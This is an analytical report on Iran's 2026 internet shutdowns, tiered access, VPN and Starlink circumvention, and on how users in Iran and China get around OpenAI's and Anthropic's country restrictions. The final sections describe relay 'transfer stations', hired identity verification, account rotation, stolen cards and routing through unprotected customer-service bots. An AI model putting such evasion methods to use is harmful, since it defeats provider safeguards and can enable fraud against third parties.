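The allowlist had governed public access for about a month when the United States and Israel began air strikes on 28 February. Traffic into Iran collapsed again at 07:06 UTC. The monitor NetBlocks put connectivity at about 4% of normal that day and 1% a day later. Iranian reports put the shutdown at 88 days up to 26 May. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86, because most Iranian machines did not disappear from their scan data until 1 March.

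The authorities had exceptions ready for the second shutdown. In *Iran's Internet Blackout*, Madory (2026) compared traffic during the two shutdowns using data from Kentik, the network monitoring company where he works. Almost no traffic entered Iran in the first ten days of the January shutdown. Noticeably more entered in the first ten days of the second, and the permitted traffic kept growing. By mid-April it was orders of magnitude above January's level (at least a hundredfold, if he means the phrase literally), but still only a fraction of normal traffic.

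More traffic does not necessarily mean that many more people were connected. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka probed one address in each announced block of Iranian addresses, and about 97% of the blocks returned nothing between 7 and 25 April. The reachable share stayed near 2% until late May. The researchers traced an apparent sevenfold rise in Iranian machines in another company's scans during April and May to equipment at the gateway that was forging replies.

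Both findings can be right if the extra traffic went to a small number of addresses, or to mobile customers, whom probes from abroad seldom reach. The second explanation fits how Iran expanded access that spring, because it sold the new connections through mobile operators.

Officials also became more candid about who deserved a connection. On 10 March the government spokesperson, Fatemeh Mohajerani, promised opportunities to "those who can carry our voice further". Five days later the US broadcaster CBS asked the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, why he could appear by video while millions of Iranians were offline. He replied that he was "the voice of Iranians". The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US research institute, sees these statements as a change because officials were now openly defending access as a political tool.

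### Internet Pro

By mid-April, mobile operators were advertising Internet Pro, a paid connection that bypassed the shutdown for approved customers. Reza Alizadeh, chair of the parliamentary committee on industries and mines, described a staged rollout on 20 April in Iran International's *Iran to grant selective internet access to businesses via ‘internet pro’* (2026). Holders of commercial cards, which Iranians need to import and export goods, received access first, through the Chamber of Commerce, followed by organisations involved in production, industry and trade. Officials were still verifying the identities of smaller producers.

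A week later Mohajerani confirmed that the Supreme National Security Council had approved the scheme "to preserve businesses during times of crisis". Reuters (2026) described it as temporary.

The three operators charged similar prices. Tehran Bureau reports that Irancell charged about 2 million tomans for 50 gigabytes, valid for a year, and that RighTel sold a similar package for 2,176,000 tomans to registered businesses that formally requested it. MCI charged about 40,000 tomans a gigabyte, or 2 million for 50. Ordinary service, which reached mostly domestic sites, cost about 8,000 tomans a gigabyte, a fifth as much.

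The package cost about $11, according to DW's *In Iran, internet access becomes a luxury for the few* (2026). Inflation was above 50% and many households had lost income in the war, so this was a considerable sum for an individual, though manageable for an established company. After receiving a message offering the service, a 39-year-old customer bought it "out of necessity" to keep earning, he told AFP (Gulf News, *Selective web access leaves most Iranians offline as elites log back on*).

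Applicants had to belong to an approved group as well as pay. DW lists members of the Chamber of Commerce, startups, technology companies and retailers among the eligible groups, and Factnameh adds legal institutions. Students, freelancers and anyone without recognised employment in an approved sector were ineligible. Solmaz Eikder, a researcher at Filterwatch, told DW about women in small towns and villages who had supported their families by selling dried fruit, clothes or other goods online. They had lost that income and could not apply.

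Internet Pro customers still had restricted access. The service worked only on SIM cards and had a daily limit on foreign traffic. Many customers still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube, which Iran had blocked for years. Internet Pro largely restored the filtered internet that Iranians had used before 2026, but customers had to pay a fee for it. The operator also linked each account to a national identity number and a registered phone. One engineering student told DW that she was unsure whether she would accept the service even if offered it.

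No official total of Internet Pro customers appears to exist. Raaznet reports that researchers found several categories of the service with different levels of access, so a single total would combine quite different connections. Customers who lost access would also have struggled to find out who made the decision. Officials summoned MCI's chief executive to explain the service, while Irancell responded to complaints that some journalists had lost their white access by saying that operators do not set access levels.

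### Why the list grew

Tiered access began before the 2026 shutdowns. An earlier communications minister, Mohammad-Javad Azari Jahromi, argued that levels of access should vary by profession, and Sharif University tested the idea using approved addresses. After the June 2025 war, the Supreme Council of Cyberspace approved rules on access for digital businesses, and selected companies regained service under a pilot. According to NIAC's *Iran Moves Toward Tiered Internet Access Amid Post-War Security Justifications*, the government also extended what Mohajerani called "freer internet" to journalists but did not immediately publish the rules. Each group could make a reasonable case for an exception, and officials could grant it without changing the policy for everyone else.

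Business losses greatly increased the pressure in 2026. In late January the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, put the cost of the shutdown at about 5 trillion tomans a day, roughly $45 million at the time. Ali Hakim Javadi, head of a computer industry body, estimated 2 to 3 trillion, The Jerusalem Post reports. Hashemi's figure is larger than the daily output of the digital economy, which economists put at about 3 trillion tomans, according to Iran International, so it presumably includes losses at businesses that sell offline but rely on the internet for orders, payments or suppliers.

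Filterwatch reports that online businesses could survive an internet cut of about 20 days, and that around 10 million people depended on the digital economy for their livelihoods. The January reopening started as the 20-day limit approached, and Filterwatch sees it partly as an attempt to save the economy while keeping control of social media.

Officials also widened the list by granting access as a favour. They can hand out white SIM cards easily, and each recipient has reason to stay on good terms with whoever granted the card. Withdrawing the cards is harder, because the people who would lose them include officials, reporters and the government's own advocates. That may help explain why Pezeshkian's ban had so little visible effect. In late May, a state newspaper still listed white SIM cards among the few ways to get online.

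Internet Pro also brought in money, but too little to offset the losses from the shutdown. A million customers paying $11 each for packages lasting up to a year would have produced $11 million. Abbas Ashtiani of Iran's ICT guild estimated the losses at $30 million to $35 million a day, or about $2.6 billion to $3.1 billion over 88 days. The fees could still have influenced the operators, who collected them while businesses throughout the economy bore most of the losses.

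Factnameh argues that Internet Pro let the authorities prolong a shutdown without paralysing the economy. Madory similarly warns that exceptions relieve the pressure to reconnect everyone. If exporters and technology companies can work, the people with the best access to ministers have less reason to demand a general reopening. The shutdown that had few exceptions began to ease after about ten days, while the one that had many lasted 88 days. But the longer shutdown began during a war, which gave the government a stronger reason to continue, so the difference cannot be attributed to the exceptions alone.

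The exceptions also failed to satisfy many businesses. On 12 April Tehran's e-commerce association demanded the immediate and full restoration of internet access, according to IntelliNews' *Tehran e-commerce body demands internet restoration immediately* (2026). The Tehran Chamber of Commerce estimates that Iran has at least 500,000 shops on Instagram, supporting about a million jobs. Internet Pro helped these shops little, because owners who qualified still needed a VPN to use Instagram and most of their customers were offline.

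### The security argument

The government justified both shutdowns on security grounds. Financial Tribune reports that Mohajerani said that the early January unrest had a security dimension and that the government had acted on the advice of security policymakers. A presidential aide, Ghaempanah, apologised for the cut but called such measures "unavoidable" when the Islamic Republic is under attack. During the war, officials argued that a shutdown denied intelligence to Iran's enemies and limited cyberattacks.

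Javadi Yeganeh, a sociologist at Tehran University, called the restrictions "discriminatory and humiliating". He objected that military officials and diplomats kept full access even though they were more likely than ordinary people to be targets of cyberattacks. Madory adds that selling unrestricted connections to businesses further weakened the case for the restrictions.

A defender of the policy could argue that a state at war needs its diplomats and commanders online, and that a few thousand known connections are easier to watch than tens of millions. This would justify exceptions for people with essential duties and good protection, but not giving commentators access because they support the government, which is the criterion Mohajerani gave in March. The argument also fits poorly with a service that charged a fee and selected customers by profession, unless the operators also checked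 the security of customers' devices.

Some members of the government rejected the security argument. In Iran Daily's *Gov’t moves to restore Internet access after wartime blackout*, deputy communications minister Ehsan Chitsaz warned that long shutdowns can weaken national security by causing economic, social and technological crises. First Vice-President Mohammad Reza Aref compared them to closing a highway to all vehicles because of one bad driver. He said some of the opposition to reopening came from personal preferences and corporate interests.

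### Reopening, and the bill that followed

On 25 May the headquarters that Pezeshkian had set up under Aref approved reconnection by nine votes and sent the decision to the president. The following day, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka's probes recorded some 430 blocks of Iranian addresses changing status together within about 18 hours. The timing was almost identical in probes from Istanbul, Frankfurt, Amsterdam, Singapore and New York, which suggests one central change rather than many by separate operators. The share of blocks that responded rose from about 2% to 10.5%. As at the start of the shutdown, the announced routes hardly changed.

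The restoration was incomplete for users. On 28 May, Maziar Nourbakhsh of the Tehran Chamber of Commerce said that foreign access was still below its pre-January level. Arab Times' *Iran Official Says Internet Shutdown Losses Cannot Be Recovered* (2026) also reports that a hardline member of parliament called the reopening illegal. Security agencies used the renewed connections to look for people who had been in contact with journalists abroad, according to an account carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

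There is less evidence about the following months. *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026) describes access on 1 December as more expensive and still restricted, but this comes from an opposition outlet and is weak evidence without independent measurements.

Legislation could make the restrictions last longer. Parliament has considered versions of an internet control bill since 2018, but public opposition has repeatedly delayed them. According to Filterwatch, the version submitted in November 2025 would give the Supreme National Security Council binding authority over access at the international gateway. It would also require state agencies to provide digital services only through the NIN, and criminalize producing, distributing or using VPNs.

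RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill* reported on 3 September that lawmakers had received a new draft internet bill in 2026. Critics said it mirrored an earlier bill that parliament had abandoned after an outcry. Radio Farda, RFE/RL's Persian service, identifies the earlier bill as the "protection" bill, from which the 2025 version also descends. The 2025 and 2026 texts may still have different provisions.

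The Tehran newspaper Etemad reported on 29 October that a special parliamentary committee was reviewing the bill, according to *Iranian Regime's Parliament Moves to Tighten Internet Controls* (Galestan, 2026), published on an opposition group's website. *Iran's internet bill targets anonymity by tying accounts to real identities* (Abedi, 2026) confirms that a bill that would require online services to verify their users' identities was still before parliament on 21 November. Iranian operators can already link a mobile connection to a named person, and the bill would extend that link to the accounts the person uses.

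## How Iranians got around the gateways, and what the state did about it

Most Iranian internet users were evading the filters long before 2026. The usual method is a VPN or similar tool, known locally as a "filter-breaker", which hides requests for blocked sites inside an encrypted connection that the gateway lets through. Some people bypass the gateway with a satellite terminal or a phone signal from across the border. Others borrow or buy access to a connection the state has approved for someone else. Iranians used all of these methods in 2026, and which ones worked depended largely on whether the gateway was using a blocklist or an allowlist.

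### How many people used VPNs, and who made money from them

Parliament's research centre surveyed 1,100 people in December 2024. Of the 914 who answered a question about VPNs, 49.4% used a free one, 30.3% a paid one and 18.9% none, according to Tom's Guide's *80% of Iranians are using VPNs to access the internet*. The Sharif Governance and Policy Think Tank found that year that about 83% of internet users relied on VPNs, according to Stimson Center's *The VPN Epidemic in Iran*. In a later poll by a state-run research institute, 14% said they did not use a VPN and 53% said they turned theirs on for specific tasks, according to Iran International. The Tehran E-Commerce Association, a critic of the restrictions, estimated in August 2025 that more than 86% used VPNs. State bodies and their critics have opposite reasons to distort the figure, but their estimates are similar, so a share of at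 least four in five seems fairly reliable.

Iran outlawed "unauthorised" VPNs in February 2024, in effect making it illegal to use one without a permit, according to TechRadar's *Nearly 90% of Iranians now use a VPN to bypass internet censorship*. The later surveys show no sign that the ban reduced use. The internet bill submitted in 2025 would make using a VPN a crime, which suggests that the ban had provided little basis for prosecuting users.

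VPNs were also cheap. More than half of the people who paid for one in 2025 spent less than 200,000 tomans (about $1.05) a month, according to a poll reported by Filterwatch. Before the war, VPNs typically cost under $2 a month, and some cost 30 to 50 cents, according to *The price of access* (Payande, 2026).

Estimates of the whole market are much less reliable. In 2022 the lawmaker Mohammad Hassan Asefari claimed that VPN sellers took in more than 50 trillion tomans a year, then about $1 billion, and paid no tax. Another lawmaker, Mostafa Pourdehghan, gave the same figure in November 2025, according to Iran International's *Iran lawmaker says ‘VPN mafia’ blocking move to lift Telegram ban* (2025). The toman had lost much of its value by then, so he may have been repeating an old number. In 2024 the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, gave a range of 3 trillion to over 20 trillion tomans,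 and Peace Mark argues that the wide range shows how little officials know about the market.

A rough check against the survey figures suggests that the lawmakers' figure is somewhat high. *This is how post-war internet in Iran looks* (Habibinia, 2026) puts the number of Iranian internet users at more than 75 million. If 30% of them paid 100,000 tomans a month, they would spend about 27 trillion tomans a year. The total would be lower if families shared accounts.

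Pourdehghan blamed a "VPN mafia" for obstructing plans to unblock Telegram. The most concrete evidence of organised selling is a list of 28 companies that Azari Jahromi, the former communications minister, sent to the judiciary. Stimson Center's *Internet Filtering in Iran Boosts VPN Business, Much of It Government Owned* found no apparent follow-up. Many sellers also take payment through official banking channels, according to Independent Persian's *Connection at a cost* (2026), so the authorities could probably trace them. This is evidence that officials tolerate the trade, but it does not establish that they own the businesses or keep the filters in place to profit from VPN sales. Peace Mark objects that talk of a mafia distracts from the openly stated fear among Iran's leaders of what people might read and organise online.

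### Why the tools failed in January

Under a blocklist, a circumvention tool needs only one foreign IP address that the censors have not listed yet. Volunteers can supply these in large numbers. *Iran's Other Front* (Bazoobandi, 2026) describes how members of the diaspora lent their phones and laptops as relays for Psiphon, a circumvention service, and Tor, an anonymity network. A user's traffic goes first to a volunteer's home connection, then to the wider network. Home IP addresses change constantly, so officials cannot list them fast enough.

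Switching to a new address doesn't get around an allowlist, because the gateway refuses any address until somebody approves it. Aceto and colleagues conclude that no technique relying on ordinary internet connections could work during the January shutdown, but Filterwatch found that a few proxy services had minor success. People shared the settings for them even in the comments under state-approved news articles.

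In June 2025, by contrast, circumvention tools had remained relatively effective, according to the same Filterwatch report. Ordinary web traffic could still cross the border unless it was going to a forbidden site, so a tool that disguised its traffic as web browsing could probably still reach a server abroad.

The tools recovered whenever the authorities relaxed the allowlist. *Internet and Airstrikes* (Madory, 2026) reports that Psiphon reached more than four million daily users as service returned in late January. Bazoobandi gives a later peak of nearly 9.6 million, more than a tenth of the population. Then the war began, the gateway closed again, and the volunteers' relays were of little use, however many people offered them. TechRadar's *'Iranians want to reconnect with the outside world'* reports that Proton VPN recorded a 17,500% rise in sign-ups from Iran after the reopening in May,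 though the starting number must have been tiny.

So an allowlist defeated these tools only while it was very short. The late January list, which included Google and GitHub, was long enough to be useful to the public, but while it was in force millions of people could also reach sites that were not on it. Iranians have coined the word *melli-shekan* ("national network breaker") for the tools they need under the stricter setting, in place of *filter-shekan* ("filter-breaker").

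Keeping the list that short was expensive for people who weren't trying to evade the controls. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* reports an April estimate by Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce that the shutdown was costing up to $40 million a day directly and up to $80 million indirectly. According to Rudaw, the social affairs minister said that a million businesses had disappeared and two million people had lost their jobs, but he attributed this to the war as a whole. Domestic services also struggled to handle the users who moved to them. In mid-March the messaging service Eitaa announced that it would delete files larger than 50 megabytes to save space.

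The security benefit of shutdowns is doubtful. Mohammad Sarafraz, a member of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, said that some of the worst cyberattacks on Iran had happened during them.

### Satellites, border signals and Bluetooth

A Starlink terminal is a small dish that connects to satellites run by the US company SpaceX, so its traffic never reaches the state's gateway. Aceto and colleagues report that civil rights organisations have helped smuggle about 50,000 terminals into Iran since the 2022 protests. Bazoobandi cites unverified estimates ranging from 50,000 to more than 100,000.

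The number of users is even less certain. O'Neil, writing for the American Foreign Policy Council, estimates that 50,000 terminals connect roughly 100,000 people, while Habibinia cites estimates of about half a million, mostly in northern Tehran. The larger figure would mean five to ten people per terminal, which is possible because many owners share. Even half a million users would be less than 1% of the population.

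Most people also could not afford a terminal. Payande reports that hardware selling for about $550 in neighbouring countries cost as much as $2,000 in Iran. Residents told DW that the black-market price had risen from around $1,000 to more than $5,000. SpaceX reportedly made the service free in Iran in January, but Bazoobandi writes that it did not waive the fee during the war.

The authorities responded by jamming Starlink, drowning out its satellite signal with radio noise. Heavy jamming began around 11 January. Some areas at times lost up to 80% of packets (the small pieces in which data travels). A short text message might get through such a connection after repeated attempts, but a video call would not. Other areas had milder interference or none, so Starlink became unreliable but was not shut down nationwide.

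Filterwatch reports that volunteers used Starlink terminals to connect thousands of people in January. Some of these shared connections ran partly over Iran's domestic network, which exposed them to its failures. When power fluctuations started a fire in a data centre on 30 March, some of the shared connections went down along with home internet service, according to Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026).

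Hosseini (2026) describes another way around the gateway, in which Iranians near Iraq crossed into the Kurdistan region, or gathered at the border, to use Iraqi SIM cards and improvised hotspots. This did not help people far from the border, in cities such as Isfahan.

Some apps pass messages from phone to phone over Bluetooth, without the internet. Aceto and colleagues discuss Bitchat and an Iranian version of it, Noghteha, which had more than 72,000 downloads between 8 and 10 January. Iran went offline on the evening of the 8th, so many of these downloads must have happened before the cut or outside the country.

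Both apps could put their users in danger, and for a protester, an app that exposes names or messages may be worse than no app. Neither had gone through an independent security audit. Bitchat's developers had advertised it as secure, but in July 2025 security researchers reported several critical flaws, including two previously unknown ones. Noghteha's code is closed, so outsiders cannot check whether it has the same flaws or new ones.

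### Sharing and reselling permitted connections

Once the gateway blocked everything by default, state-approved connections became very valuable. Payande's interviewees said that from the second week of the war, sellers were offering "configurations", files that set up a phone to connect through someone else's server. Payande suspects these configurations depended on a few controlled routes out of the country.

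A network engineer whom Rudaw calls Farzad said that people with open internet access in government offices and state media secretly sold others access through those connections. He also alleged that a "mafia" in the army and security services controlled most of the market. According to him, officials wanted VPNs to be expensive but available, because people who could not get one would turn to Starlink, which is harder to control. This explanation is plausible, but it is one engineer's opinion, and he helps run a free service that competes with the sellers.

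Hemn, a phone seller, told Rudaw that the access he sold had changed hands four times before it reached him. Runak, a customer, said that her connection sometimes stopped after a day and that the sellers did not know how long the next one would last. Independent Persian also found fraud. Some sellers took the money and delivered nothing, while others cut customers off after about 200 megabytes of a two-gigabyte package and then asked them to pay again for something "more stable".

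Prices show how much an approved connection was worth:

| Connection | Tomans per gigabyte |
|---|---|
| Ordinary mobile service, mostly domestic sites | about 8,000 |
| VPN before the war | about 10,000 |
| Internet Pro, for approved customers | about 40,000 |
| Black-market configuration during the war | mostly 400,000 to 1.5 million |
| Highest price in Filterwatch's interviews | about 3 million |

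Anyone who could buy approved access at 40,000 tomans a gigabyte could therefore resell it for at least ten times as much. The legal and illegal markets also overlapped. On 2 March, Telegram channels that sold VPNs advertised a code for buying unfiltered access from the mobile operator MCI at roughly 40,000 tomans a gigabyte. Filter.Watch obtained documents that link the offer to an MCI project called the "Stable Communication Network". It is unclear whether MCI had any arrangement with the channels.

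Filterwatch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) reports that on 13 March Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, secretary of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, ordered restrictions on the white SIM cards that oil ministry employees used for transactions. Business figures, artists, athletes and media personalities also lost their access, days after the government had promised to keep its messengers online. By the evening of 14 March, most of the VPNs that had still worked were unreachable.

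Madory tracked the effect in Kentik's traffic data. Permitted traffic was already less than 1% of Iran's normal volume, and it fell sharply on 2, 5 and 15 March. At 12:00 UTC on the 15th, traffic leaving MCI's network dropped to almost nothing and stayed there for the rest of the period Filterwatch shows. Reports from inside Iran described a similar collapse at Respina, a provider with many business customers.

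This sequence fits a crackdown on sharing. If VPN sellers were running their services over white SIM cards, cutting off the cards would have cut off the VPNs and most of the remaining traffic. But the cause of the fall cannot be determined from traffic volumes. The messaging platforms Bale and Rubika also failed that weekend, and Filterwatch relays reports that MCI had disconnected from some of TIC's equipment, which could have reduced MCI's foreign traffic on its own. Madory writes only that the fall on 15 March "reportedly" coincided with a crackdown. No known order matches the two earlier falls.

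The state faced the same problem as an AI company with a resold account. Cutting off a shared connection stops everyone who uses it, which in Iran included customers the state had meant to serve, such as oil ministry staff working during a war. An AI company can at least look for signs of sharing in the requests.

Tying access to a place makes it harder to share. In late March, Sharif University restored limited foreign access for faculty, but only in designated rooms. The science ministry collected the requests and sent lists of device addresses to security authorities for approval, and students had to go through their professors. Earlier, when some universities briefly regained access on 19 March, the lawmaker Kamran Ghazanfari called it "suspicious" and asked the security agencies to intervene. Internet Pro reached far more people and was not tied to a room. Its daily cap on foreign traffic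 limited how many customers one line could serve, but did not prevent resale.

The trade continued despite the crackdown. Madory found that permitted traffic was growing again by mid-April. More than two months into the war, Hemn told Rudaw that the price of a gigabyte had halved because there were so many sellers.

### What enforcement achieved

According to Bazoobandi, a law passed in 2025 punishes personal use of Starlink with up to two years in prison, and distributing terminals or importing them for sale with up to five. If the authorities decide that the user meant to challenge the state or commit espionage, the penalty is death.

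Officials announced many arrests and seizures. A man in Shiraz was arrested for allegedly selling Starlink access across several provinces (Dawn, *Man arrested in Iran for running Starlink network*, 2026). On 17 March the intelligence ministry announced that it had confiscated hundreds of terminals (The New Arab, *Iranian intelligence seizes hundreds of Starlink devices as internet blackout continues*, 2026). Authorities in Yazd province reportedly blocked 61 bank accounts linked to Starlink users. On 30 March the national police chief, Ahmad-Reza Radan, announced 46 arrests in 19 provinces and the seizure of 139 terminals and routers.

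These figures come from the state, and officials had reason to make them sound large. Even so, 139 devices would be less than 0.3% of 50,000 terminals, and a thousand would be 2%, so the seizures can have had little direct effect on the number in use. They may have mattered more as a deterrent, because people Filterwatch interviewed said that fear of surveillance and of being reported had discouraged them from jointly buying a terminal.

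Police treated VPN sellers and users less consistently. In Kerman they arrested a man accused of selling VPNs to more than 300 people, according to Arab Times' *Iran Internet Blackout Enters 39th Day; Police Arrest Alleged VPN Seller* (2026). Hemn received only two warnings at his shop. On 28 March the authorities reportedly detained a teacher in Khuzestan solely for using a VPN. Rudaw writes that the authorities detained thousands of people for going online without permission, but gives no source for the number.

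Threats reached many more people than arrests did. Filterwatch (2026) describes text messages from a sender labelled "POLICE" that warned some users about repeated attempts to connect. Others were warned that they could lose their SIM cards or face legal action. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) reports warnings that merely trying to reach the global internet could lead to prosecution for "collaborating with the enemy".

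Independent Persian found no definitive evidence on whether the police could really identify VPN users, but pointed out that the allowlist made identifying them easier. With more than 98% of people offline, an encrypted connection abroad stands out, which it didn't when most of the country was running a VPN. Paying for a VPN through a bank also leaves a record of the buyer's name.

The shutdown most completely excluded people with little money or no pressing need for the internet at work. Filterwatch's *The Right to Internet* (2026) draws on interviews with 16 adults and four adolescents, chosen for variety and not as a representative sample. Many older and poorer people had given up on foreign sites and gone back to satellite television, text messages and phone calls. One woman's mother, who lived alone, lost her video calls several times a week with her sisters in the United States. Teenagers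 who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork turned to GapGPT, a domestic chatbot that one of them called "not completely terrible".

Programmers, traders and freelancers mostly stayed online and paid more. The interviewees reported prices from $0.88 to $17.65 a gigabyte. The minimum wage was about $0.48 an hour, so a gigabyte at the top price cost almost 37 hours' pay at that wage. Some had foreign employers who covered the bill. But paying did not guarantee a usable connection. An engineer in Mashhad who worked remotely for an Australian company bought an expensive VPN and still could not reliably upload his files.

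Estimates of how many people stayed connected differ widely. Independent Persian put the figure at less than 2% of the population in early April, including holders of white SIM cards. Filterwatch's interviewees, in a report published in late May, guessed that between 10% and 40% of the people they knew were still getting online. Access had grown between the two estimates, and the interviewees lived in cities, where more people depend on the internet for work.

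Controls remained tight after the reopening in May. A source in Iran's communications sector told Habibinia that the authorities were updating their blocklists hour by hour, so new workarounds soon stopped working. Habibinia adds that security agencies had set traps for people trying to get Starlink.

Payande concludes that the restrictions made access more unequal without reducing use. That may be true of the business owners and technical workers among the ten people interviewed for that study, but a national poll taken after the reopening suggests that use fell more widely. About three-quarters of users still relied on circumvention tools, somewhat fewer than in the earlier surveys. According to Filterwatch's *Network Monitoring, July 2026* (2026), the share of heavy internet users had fallen sharply since June 2025, and the average user now spent about four hours a day online, 39% below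 the global average.

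## Company country bans: ChatGPT in Iran and Claude in China

Iranians who got past the state's gateway in 2026 still had to get around OpenAI's own restrictions to use ChatGPT. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) notes that developers cannot reach OpenAI's API directly from Iran, Russia or China. OpenAI also warns that it may suspend accounts that use or resell the API from unsupported countries.

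Either the state or the company can therefore shut Iranian users out alone, but neither can let them in alone.

### ChatGPT on Iran's allowlist

For a few weeks in early 2026, the Iranian government allowed access to ChatGPT while OpenAI still barred users in Iran. Eghtesad Online (2026), an Iranian outlet, reported on 25 January that the public had regained access to certain AI platforms. Most of the other services on the government's allowlist were ones people need for work, so officials probably saw ChatGPT as a work tool too.

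State approval of ChatGPT did little for users who connected openly, because OpenAI blocked requests from Iranian addresses. Users had to appear to be in another country, usually by using a VPN, and the allowlist was supposed to block VPNs. Anyone with a working VPN could reach ChatGPT whether or not the state had approved it. Many people probably did so in late January, when circumvention tools recovered, but the wartime shutdown ended that access a month later.

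OpenAI has a legal reason to refuse Iranians. US sanctions forbid American companies from supplying most services to Iran, with exceptions for tools that help people communicate. The broadest exception, the Treasury's General License D-2 of September 2022, covers services including social media, video calls, online learning and automated translation. It came out two months before ChatGPT and does not mention AI models. A lawyer could argue that a chatbot belongs with translation and learning tools, but a company that relied on this argument and lost would face penalties that it could avoid by refusing all Iranians. Payment is another obstacle, because Iranian bank cards do not work with foreign merchants.

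Some Iranians used domestic services instead, such as GapGPT, which teenagers turned to during the war. A chatbot that works while the gateway is shut must either run a model inside Iran or pass questions to a model abroad over an approved connection. In the second case it would be a reseller that depended on the state's permission and on the foreign company not noticing. What the teenagers described does not show which kind of service GapGPT was.

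The government has also backed its own platform. In March 2025 Hossein Afshin, the vice-president for science, presented a prototype built with Sharif University, and officials promoted it as able to keep working during an internet cut. A model that runs inside Iran avoids both gates, but its users depend on what Iranian developers can build with the chips they can get.

### How Anthropic tries to identify customers from China

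China is under no comparable ban on services, but Anthropic excludes it by company policy. In July 2026, the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan argued in *Anthropic拟全面封禁地下通道* that US restrictions focused on computing power, so Chinese customers who used Claude were breaking only Anthropic's terms of service and risked only losing their accounts.

Anthropic also enforces its policy more strictly than its competitors enforce theirs. According to WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*, people in China can generally use ChatGPT with a VPN, a foreign phone number and an international payment method. Claude users who take the same precautions often report that Anthropic has suspended their accounts without warning.

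*How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) describes the layers of checks that Anthropic has added, in order. Anthropic first checks whether a request comes from an internet address in a supported country. A new customer must then supply a foreign phone number, a foreign credit card and a billing address that matches the card. A foreign phone number and card are usually good evidence of where a person lives, but both are for sale.

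Another weakness of address checks is that successful evasion looks like ordinary use in a permitted country. In April 2026, Singapore had the world's highest use of Claude per person. Qian suggests that some of this use came from China, and mentions using Claude from the mainland through a Singapore connection. But Singapore is also a rich city with many technology companies, so the ranking alone cannot show how much of its traffic came from elsewhere.

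On 5 September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the entity operates. A Singapore company wholly owned by a firm in Hangzhou would lose access, even if all its staff and computers were in Singapore. If the Hangzhou firm held only 40% and no other Chinese company had a stake, the Singapore company could keep it. Anthropic had noticed that companies from restricted regions were gaining access through subsidiaries registered elsewhere, and it describes itself as the only frontier AI company that explicitly refuses to sell to them.

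A sign-up form does not provide the information needed to enforce an ownership rule, since a subsidiary can truthfully give a Singapore address and pay with a Singapore card. In July 2026 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies had kept using Claude despite the rule. *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026) relays the Financial Times's finding that the payments company Ant had access to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, through workarounds. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) also names ByteDance, the owner of TikTok.

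Xinzhiyuan describes how Chinese companies got around the ban. Some employees opened personal accounts abroad and their companies reimbursed them. Some companies had a foreign subsidiary buy business accounts, which engineers in China then used over the company's internal network. Others had the subsidiary buy access to Claude through Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* also mentions the Azure route. Because Microsoft signs up Azure customers, Anthropic depends on Microsoft to find out who owns them.

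Most recently, Anthropic added identity checks. In April 2026 it began asking selected users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie. It does this for certain uses or when an account looks suspicious, so most customers never see the request. Qian calls Claude the first major consumer AI service to check identity this strictly.

A matched face and document are much harder to fake than a phone number, but sellers can hire a real person to do the check. Qian reports that agents recruit people in poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to complete verification in person, though this rests on informal conversations and desk research. An earlier trade involving Worldcoin, a project that identifies people by their irises, is better documented. Sellers offered iris scans collected in Cambodia and Kenya for less than $30. People who complete verification for others take on a lasting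 risk, because a buyer can use the same data to open a bank account in their name.

Anthropic also tried a hidden check, which damaged trust in the company. The security researcher Adnane Khan found that versions of Claude Code since April 2026 checked the computer's time zone whenever a user had set the program to connect through a relay. If the time zone matched certain regions, the program altered the punctuation of the date it sent with each request, which Anthropic's servers could detect but users would not see. An Anthropic employee confirmed this, called it an experiment from March and promised to remove the code in the next release. A time zone is weak evidence of a violation, since a business traveller's laptop may stay on its home time zone in a country that Anthropic serves.

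### How a transfer station works

Individual developers in China mostly rely on the transfer stations to get past these checks. The customer's software sends its requests to the station's server outside China, which forwards them to Anthropic under one of the station's many accounts and returns the answers. The customer pays in yuan through WeChat or Alipay and needs neither a VPN nor a foreign card.

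Few sellers run the whole business. According to Qian, account merchants register or buy Claude accounts in bulk, other firms supply the phone numbers and payment cards, and technicians study Anthropic's software for changes in how it detects abuse. The station operator rotates the accounts and spreads customers' requests across them. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale from the operator and sell it to individuals on shopping sites such as Taobao. If Anthropic closes one station's accounts, the merchants who supplied them can still sell to another station.

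The sponsor list of sub2api, a free program that many stations run, is some independent evidence for this picture. The security company Team Cymru counted 26 commercial sponsors on the program's page, according to *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026). Fifteen sell access to AI models through relays, seven sell connections that appear to come from private homes, and two sell accounts.

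Providers charge by the token, a fragment of a word. Stations usually sell a dollar's worth of Claude tokens for one yuan, about 14 cents. Qian puts the discount at 70% to 90%. China Newsweek's *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026) quotes an advertisement from this year for "pure-blooded" Claude at 0.07 times the official rate.

On Iran's black market, by contrast, a gigabyte of foreign access during the war cost at least ten times what approved customers paid, because working connections were scarce. A station in China can rent a server abroad and buy accounts as it needs them, so Anthropic's ban has not produced the same scarcity.

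Stations can sell below Anthropic's price because many of them pay even less. Some collect the free credit that Anthropic gives new accounts, or buy other customers' unused allowances. Some split a $200 monthly subscription among several people, since heavy use of the flat-rate plan yields far more tokens than $200 would buy through the API. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that also found stolen credit cards, reversed card payments and requests sent through other companies' unprotected customer-service bots. Nobody has established how much of the supply comes from fraud.

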